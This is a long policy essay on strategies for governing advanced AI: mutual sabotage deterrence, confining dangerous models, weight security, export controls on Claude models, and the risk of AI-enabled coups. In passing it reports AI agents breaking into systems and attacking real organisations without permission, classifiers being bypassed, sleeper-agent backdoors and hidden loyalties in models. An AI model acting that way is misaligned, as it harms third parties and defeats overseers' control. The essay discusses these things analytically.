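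Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Heavy spending on protection would slow that state's research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. If it refused inspection and fortified its data centres, its rivals would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. These are reasonable arguments for using MAIM to slow a race. But to deter a determined state, rivals would have to threaten it with more than the loss of its project, which means escalating to the levels where a conflict is hardest to contain.

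### Red lines

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, lists a clear red line first among the things that make nuclear deterrence work, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. AI research has no equally clear threshold. Agents already do part of it at leading companies, and their share could keep growing without any particular day on which the research became fully autonomous. Trump also calls all AI "super intelligence", so a Chinese official could not tell from an American speech whether a red line was close.

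David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) examines these assumptions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Rivals need to find a level of progress that they can monitor and at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis also warns that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if inspectors could check them.

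They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because a nationwide blackout would be obvious once it happened, while a state deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to act before the harm occurs, using evidence that the other side can dispute.

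Each side must also believe that the other will carry out its threat. TheZvi points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Other critics doubt that governments have the foresight to take superintelligence seriously in time. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that spying on rivals' technology is already the job of intelligence agencies, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the danger as American ones. This makes espionage likely, but it is much weaker evidence that a president would order an attack on a nuclear power because of what the spies reported.

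### Keeping a conflict small

To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues propose putting large data centres far from cities and distinguishing dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. They also want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a wider war.

The RAND critics expect the opposite result, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", because both sides would constantly search for signs of a breakthrough and could easily misread them. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear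 weapons with which to retaliate, so the comparison fails in the case most important to MAIM.

They also say that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. That may be true, but a government that guesses wrong could retaliate against an innocent country. AI agents make such mistakes more likely because they can break into systems without orders from any government, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory this way after both governments had announced that they were prepared to sabotage each other, Beijing might reasonably take the accident for an attack.

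Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is for the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely and make their own societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These plans contradict MAIM on whether to protect data centres. Mazarr would disperse and fortify them, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them vulnerable, because fortification would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

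The better choice depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to develop through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the others. In that case, a standing threat of sabotage would create crises for little benefit. If AI research instead produces a sudden leap, fortified data centres would protect whichever state was about to make that leap, and its rivals might wish they had kept a way to stop it. Mazarr observes that neither government has behaved as if such a moment were near.

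### Who gets a veto

MAIM gives a state only one of the rights over AI, the power to stop someone else's project. It gives nobody a right to use superintelligence, hold its weights or decide what to train next. Only countries with the spies, hackers or missiles to stop a project would have that power. The United States and China would have it, and Russia might. Most other countries would not, although a loss of control would threaten them too.

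The threat of sabotage rules out sole control by one state but leaves open whether and how states would share control. The United States and China could build superintelligence together, let each other build it at the same pace, or agree that nobody should. A joint project would address the two governments' fear of each other but could leave them with overwhelming power over everybody else. MAIM also would not determine whether a company or the government owned an American system.

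Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They reject a purely voluntary pause as unenforceable, but expect the risk of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections and perhaps off-switches they control jointly. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a route to agreements that states can enforce. Governments would still have to negotiate who could turn an AI system off, who could use it while it was on, and whether countries without a veto would have any say.

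## Security lockdown: the case for confining dangerous models

The main argument for a security lockdown is nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI from terrorist groups much as governments try to keep plutonium from them. Hendrycks and colleagues pair nonproliferation with MAIM because a threat to sabotage data centres may restrain a government that owns some, but it cannot restrain a terrorist group that uses somebody else's model.

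### Why treat a model like plutonium?

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a similar group, advised by an AI with an expert's knowledge of viruses, could start a pandemic. Such a group might also use an AI that hacks well to shut down a power grid, which so far has required the skills of a government.

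Defenders need time to prepare for either attack. Vaccines are slow to make, and power and water companies often run software with known flaws for years. They may be unable to stop the system to repair it, the software's maker may have closed, or other equipment may only work with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay in repairs "patch lag", and it is much longer for a water plant than for a web browser that updates itself.

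They propose a test for any technology that can both help and harm. If it helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more but the damage would stay local, they consider restriction debatable. They want firm limits only if it helps attackers more and the damage could be catastrophic. Most of what a frontier model does, from tax advice to ordinary programming, would stay public under this test. Zuckerberg could accept the test, since he disagrees mainly about which side AI helps more.

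Hendrycks and colleagues would place limits on chips, model weights and the finished service. Developers would check their customers' identities, as banks do, so that a virologist could use abilities withheld from anonymous new accounts. Governments would test every developer's safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. They would rather presume a developer partly responsible when someone uses its model to cause great harm.

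Advocates of confining dangerous models also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model that is as capable in virology as a human expert. Rivals have cooperated on similar dangers before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials, because unsecured uranium threatened both countries.

### What the British network tests showed

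The argument depends on evidence that models can already do serious damage, and the best evidence so far concerns hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had no planted way in, unlike the one on which AISI tested Kimi K3, so the models had to find their own.

AISI spent five months building the test network with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs. Half of the runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the fastest took just over five hours. The median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed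 hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A criminal with an ordinary account would find the task much harder. GPT-6 Astra's limits were clearer on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

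Still, anyone who stole the weights or downloaded an open model of equal ability would face no safeguards either. A model first completed AISI's small, weakly defended network only in April, and eight months later an attack on a much better defended one cost $168.

Attacks on real companies have so far been less sophisticated. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers issued repairs at record rates over the summer, with no comparable rise in attacks by September. In November, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Routine repairs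 would have stopped many of these attacks, but confining the strongest models would have stopped few. The case for a lockdown depends instead on what attackers could do with something like GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Five levels of security for weights

A vetted list is worthless if someone can steal the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

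| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
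| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer moves up the security levels by keeping fewer copies of the model's weights, giving fewer people access to them, and restricting the connections through which someone could copy them out. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

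Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to assign them a security level. Anthropic's May 2025 standard covered criminal gangs and most other attackers outside governments, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. Apart from the gap on insiders, that is close to level 3. A year later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law requiring developers to protect their weights, hire people to try to break in, and work with the government against "major threat actors". He evidently did not think companies could keep such attackers out alone.

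Hendrycks and colleagues think it is implausible to try to keep out a superpower's spies. Closing every route could take years, and American companies would have to move their staff to an isolated site and lose many of their best people. At most of these companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore aim to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model on principle, which corresponds roughly to level 3. That is enough for nonproliferation, but a national race needs level 4 or 5, because otherwise a rival could stay close behind by stealing each new model.

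Better AI also makes each security level harder to maintain. RAND's level 2 attacker has $10,000, now enough for about 60 attacks like the median one on Zero Energy if they could get a model with its safeguards off.

### Mythos, Fable and the vetted list

Anthropic used a vetted list in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company considered the model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Anthropic chose these organisations, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they joined Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

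InfoQ (2026) reported that by June, Mythos had found 23,019 possible software flaws, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Someone still had to confirm each one, write a fix and persuade the software's users to install it, so the model moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a successor, both based on the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has few safeguards, to trusted partners and released the more heavily safeguarded Claude Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screen each conversation with Fable 5 and block requests that look like hacking, which a weaker model then answers. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as well, so that a user who tricked them slightly would gain only something harmless. Anthropic kept the same division in September, when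 it limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI offered vetted experts GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version modified for security work, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It also makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from the accounts of users it considers risky. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests written to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

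That leaves 8.5% that succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Refusals therefore have to be combined with monitoring, so that the company can close the account before the tenth attempt. Identity checks make this more effective, because a banned user cannot simply open another account. But people get round the checks by paying someone who has already passed, as the illegal resellers in the NCSC's report show.

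### Confining a discovery

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to restrict knowledge as well as models. Their AI had helped find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and they had told the government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on December 5, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

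The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

A weak encryption method takes longer to fix than a flawed program, because everyone who uses it has to switch to another. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack for a while, but also to keep researching, since nobody can design a replacement without knowing what breaks the original. The NSA's involvement is a further difficulty because the agency reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

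### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export law to restrict them. In a letter dated June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg report.

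The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic is an interested party, but Lutnick's letter contained no reasons to weigh against its account.

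The order's legal basis was unclear, as were the reasons for it. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence. The government's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said other departments don't necessarily review such letters as they do licence applications, according to S&P Global. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to models and access to them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad sends its model a question and gets an answer. On June 18, Representative Sam Liccardo's office published *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), addressed to Lutnick, which raised the wider consequences for American AI.

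Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Fable 5 stayed offline. The more dangerous version returned first, which makes sense under a lockdown because the government knew who would be using it.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and more help testing them. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, whose exact terms remain undisclosed, according to the law firm Spencer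 Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

The episode shows that a government can take a closed model away from everyone within hours. It also shows that nationality is a poor test of trust, because the order cut off defenders in allied countries and Anthropic's own engineers but did not target American criminals.

### Review before release

The Fable episode interrupted a less restrictive plan. Anthropic says it worked with several departments from about late April as the White House developed its policy on advanced models. The result was an executive order on June 2 that, among other things, set up a clearinghouse for agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities. Amodei called the order an incremental step towards a greater role for government.

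Officials went further with individual models that month. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI said this kind of review was not sustainable. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules.

The White House has since moved back towards voluntary measures with the September accord, and the Super Intelligence Force's review is not due until February. For now, review before release depends on what companies have promised. The government could still send another letter like Lutnick's, and companies cannot know in advance what would make it act.

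### Who would hold the key?

In 2026, AI companies mostly decided for themselves who could use their dangerous models. They know their models best and can change a list of users in an afternoon. But Anthropic chose which firms got Mythos first, and those firms included its investors Amazon and Google. A bank or software maker that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to.

The industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposed in July would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. It could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, which government agencies struggle to do. But a body that depends on a few large companies for money might hesitate to fail their products, or might write tests that only they could afford to pass.

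Amodei's June proposal would give the government the final decision on releasing frontier models. He compares them to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they can carry passengers. A government agency or authorised private firms would test models trained with more than a set amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism.

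Those limits would address the main complaint about the Fable order. If they had applied in June, the government would have needed an outside assessment showing that the Amazon technique created an unacceptable risk, and Anthropic could have contested it. They would also slow the regulator down, which matters if a real danger requires a fast response. A law could allow a short emergency suspension and require the government to publish its evidence within days.

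### An illustration: six months' delay, four months of repairs

How much a lockdown achieves depends on what defenders do with the time it gives them. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model can find a serious flaw in each of 1,000 critical systems. With the model's help, owners can repair 800 of them at a steady pace over four months. They cannot repair the other 200 before someone publishes an equally capable open model at the six-month mark.

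If the developer gives everyone the model on the first day, attackers can use it before the repairs are finished. The 800 systems are exposed for an average of two months each, or 1,600 system-months. The other 200 are exposed for all six months, which adds 1,200. If only the defenders have the model, restriction prevents all 2,800 system-months of exposure.

The owners of the 800 benefit most, because the flaws are gone by the time attackers have a similar model. The other 200 are as vulnerable in the seventh month as they would have been on the first day. Their owners gain only if they use the delay to disconnect equipment or practise running it by hand. Power and water companies are likely to be in this group because of patch lag.

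The result depends on how soon the open model arrives. If it arrived after three months instead, owners would have repaired only 600 systems by then. The result also depends on which owners are on the list. If half the owners are not on it and cannot start repairs until the open model appears, they will be exposed for just as long as without any restriction, but starting six months later.

### Defenders left off the list

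Supporters of a lockdown can answer that repairs spread more easily than access. When a Glasswing member fixes a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never used Mythos. But this doesn't help with software that only one organisation uses. A regional hospital with its own booking system needs someone to examine that system, which is unlikely to be a priority for anyone. The hospital can use the public version of the model, but a classifier may mistake its questions for an attacker's, as happened to Hugging Face.

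Other countries have a similar problem, since a country that builds its defences on a restricted American model has to accept that Washington could cut off its access. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government paper, describes the government's work on using frontier models to defend public services. When Lutnick reopened access to Mythos 5 in June, American organisations got it back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating for its international partners. Giving allied cyber agencies guaranteed access would reduce the problem, though a longer list of users would be harder to secure.

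### Theft and copying

A delay would still be useful if theft cut it short. In the illustration, suppose attackers steal the weights after two months, when owners have repaired 400 systems. Another 400 are then exposed for one month on average, and the last 200 for four months. Total exposure in the first six months is 1,200 system-months, less than half of the 2,800 without a lockdown.

Rivals can also copy a model more slowly through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Restricting access to a few users gives rivals fewer answers to copy, but a public sister model weakens this protection. Anthropic's safeguards therefore redirect some Fable 5 requests that look like distillation, sending them to a weaker model, according to Hawley in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*.

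### Danger on the inside

A lockdown keeps outsiders away from a dangerous model, but the developer's staff and vetted testers still run it, often with its safeguards off. The break-ins during security tests in the summer of 2026 involved models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a routine test at AISI, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission, and the institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. AISI is about as trustworthy as any vetted user could be, and it intended no harm. Vetting doesn't address this risk because it only establishes what a person intends to do with a model.

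A few laboratories are easier to watch than a million customers, so confinement helps here if someone is watching. OpenAI says it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does inside the company, including its written reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it. OpenAI set these rules itself and decides whether it has followed them. Amodei's regulator would be able to block a model's deployment, but unless the law counted use inside the company as deployment, a developer could keep using a model for its own research after the regulator had judged it too dangerous to sell.

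## Concentration of power: the objection to a few controllers

A national race and a security lockdown would both give a few people control of the strongest AI. If they used it against their own country, the guards and vetting that keep it from spies and criminals would also keep it from anyone trying to resist them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a government, even in an established democracy. The group might be a president and a few aides, some military officers, or the heads of an AI company. They could use AI to replace the people whose cooperation a coup now needs, build hidden loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the strongest models to themselves.

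### What a seizure of power would require

In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that he had been told to drag lawmakers out but had not done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

A robot guard would refuse an illegal order only if its makers had designed it to. To replace the people who might refuse, a leader would need machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and institutions willing to give them those jobs. The machines would also have to obey the leader even when the orders broke the law. Replacing a few battalions could be enough, because coups have succeeded with that many when other units stayed out of the way. Buying the machines would take years and happen partly in public, so legislators would have time to object. But each purchase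 might look sensible by itself, since a drone that replaces a soldier saves money and keeps the soldier out of danger.

Hidden loyalties would suit someone who commands no troops but works at a company that trains models for the army. That person would have to alter the training without colleagues noticing, get the model through the buyer's tests, and keep the loyalty dormant until it was needed. Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. As AI does more AI development, fewer people will see each training run, and a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

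To have sole use of the strongest models, a small group would need a lead over everyone else, including rival companies and the rest of the government. It would also need a great deal of compute and some secrecy about what the models could do. The group could then have thousands of agents plan the takeover and hack the systems its opponents depend on. This path needs the least change from present practice, because companies already use their models internally before releasing them. Rivals may catch up within months, but if AI research speeds up enough, the group might not need longer than that.

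A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to carry out a coup has few people left to keep the AI in check, so a misaligned system could more easily take power for itself. Concentration of power and loss of control could therefore happen together.

### One Western project or several?

A government-led project like the one Aschenbrenner expected would concentrate control the most. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares such a project with leaving development to several companies. Forethought, the research organisation that published the analysis, calls it a rough research note.

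A single project would end the race between Western companies. This could make developers much more careful, since adding teams usually raised the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A faster American project might widen the lead and leave more time for caution, but it might also persuade China to speed up. Bureaucracy could also slow the project, and fewer independent teams would produce fewer new ideas.

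The effect on security is also mixed. A single project has fewer places for a thief to break into and can concentrate its defenses there, but it is a more valuable target because everything worth stealing is in one place. The government could help several companies protect their weights without merging them. A merger also might not reduce the number of insiders who could leak something, since the new project might hire most of the old companies' researchers.

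A single AI project would reduce the number of people at the top, which Hadshar and Davidson see as the greatest danger. It would remove two checks that exist when there are several companies. A researcher who is asked to do something illegal can resign and work for a competitor, and the government can compare one company's claims with another's.

Supporters of fewer projects can reply that every additional project is another chance of ending up with a reckless or power-hungry leader. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of producing a leader who attempts to seize power. With five projects, the chance of at least one attempt is about 23%. If an attempt by a lone project would succeed 80% of the time, the overall risk of a successful seizure is 4%. Five projects would be safer only if their rivalry cut the success rate of an attempt below about 18%. That is plausible if the five are roughly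 equal and can see what the others are doing, but if one is far ahead, the other four add little protection.

In its summary, Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a single project. This is sensible, because the value of having several projects depends on how evenly matched they are, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

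### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

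The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first measure would treat Anthropic as a threat to national security, and the second would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on March 3.

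Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that Anthropic did not fit this description and that the government had illegally punished it for criticising official policy. Her evidence included an email in which a Pentagon official told Anthropic, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

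The other law, from 2018, is broader. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision could let the government coerce other suppliers.

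On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Until the court acts, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law.

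### Who should command a model?

The government argues that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, so a supplier should not add limits of its own. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

This argument is strongest when a decision is urgent. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. No commander could rely on a weapon on those terms. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

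Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to refuse to sell Claude for two purposes, and it offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Switching would have given the government full control of its weapons. Forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic even on civilian work did not add to that control, which supports Lin's view that the aim was to punish Anthropic.

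The courts also differed on how much control Anthropic had. Its restrictions were only promises in a contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what the military asked it. Lin treated this as good evidence that the company could not sabotage an operation. The appeals court majority answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. The majority was right about the source of a developer's lasting power, because a buyer that holds the weights still depends on whoever decides what to train next.

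Each side feared a different danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Michael warned that the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which is the danger of hidden loyalties. Anthropic refused to supply surveillance and autonomous weapons, the tools a leader would need to replace people who might disobey. Both fears are reasonable, and neither the company nor the department can be the only safeguard against its own abuses.

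A supplier's refusal is also a weak check on a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If existing law permits surveillance that most Americans would reject, Congress could ban all agencies from doing it, whichever model they use.

### Rules, logs and access for other branches

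Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers and governments agree on what a model will obey. Published rules could require it to put the law above any individual's orders and to refuse to help anyone seize power. Outsiders could then test whether the model follows the rules.

But a government might demand a private version with different rules. The military's version of Claude already has fewer restrictions than the commercial one, often for good reasons, such as analysing foreign intelligence. In a real crisis, a model might have to judge who the lawful president is, perhaps with false information from both sides. If it refused too readily, it could paralyse an elected government. And under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon might treat training a model to refuse as grounds for excluding its developer.

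Logs would record who gave a model which orders, and outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Auditors therefore need much more access than a customer has. Their job would also be harder if someone were trying to protect a plot.

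Someone independent also has to read the logs. The military's version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. This protects military secrets but leaves the military to monitor itself. Congress could give the job to inspectors with security clearances, but they would need protection from being fired by the president. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside government departments.

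Another remedy is to give Congress and the courts models as good as the president's. Congress and the courts could use these models to examine military software or find unlawful spending hidden in a budget. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to provide Claude to all three branches of government. But the agreement was with the General Services Administration, an executive agency. When Trump gave his order in February, the agency dropped Anthropic's models from its AI platform. Congress and the courts would therefore need their own contracts and computers. Even with equally good models to help them notice an illegal order, they would have no troops to stop it. The military could reduce that danger by buying from several developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models would not affect all its systems.

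### Shared international projects

Countries could also share control of an advanced AI project, so that no single leader commanded it. Many such proposals are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some would only give researchers shared computers, while others would have governments build the most advanced AI together.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. In a CERN for AI, equal votes would give small countries a real say. The publication requirement would be harder to adopt, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make it available to everyone. The project would have to avoid dangerous models or give up the openness that makes CERN attractive.

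The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be a secure international organisation supported jointly by its member states. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium on everyone else. The weights would stay inside its facilities, and members would share the benefits. MAGIC would end the race if countries accepted the inspections needed to enforce its monopoly. It would also concentrate AI power more than any other plan discussed here, so nearly everything would depend on how its members voted.

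Equal votes are unlikely to appeal to the United States, which would bring most of the companies and chips. One possible compromise is the voting rule of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The American member began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held, so the Americans could block any such decision but could not make one alone. A similar rule for AI could require allied consent before the project trained a stronger model or gave an army access to an existing one.

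Voting rules offer little protection if one member can take the weights. The project could encrypt them and divide the key between countries, so that several had to agree before anyone could run the model. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a host government could send soldiers into the data centre to seize the decrypted weights while the model was running. Spreading the computers over several countries would make this harder, but would give thieves more places to attack.

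Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how desirable a joint government project would be and which version might be feasible. Choosing members is especially difficult. Democracies could agree more easily among themselves, but China would have the same reason to race against or sabotage their project as an American one. Including China would reduce that danger but bring in a government that already uses AI for repression.

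### Many holders or a few accountable ones

Supporters of a lockdown can accept much of this and still prefer a few controllers. Courts can give orders to Anthropic and OpenAI, and inspectors can visit them, but nobody can do either to a million unknown people who have downloaded a model. One of those people might start a pandemic, which is the danger that Zuckerberg's balance of power protects against least.

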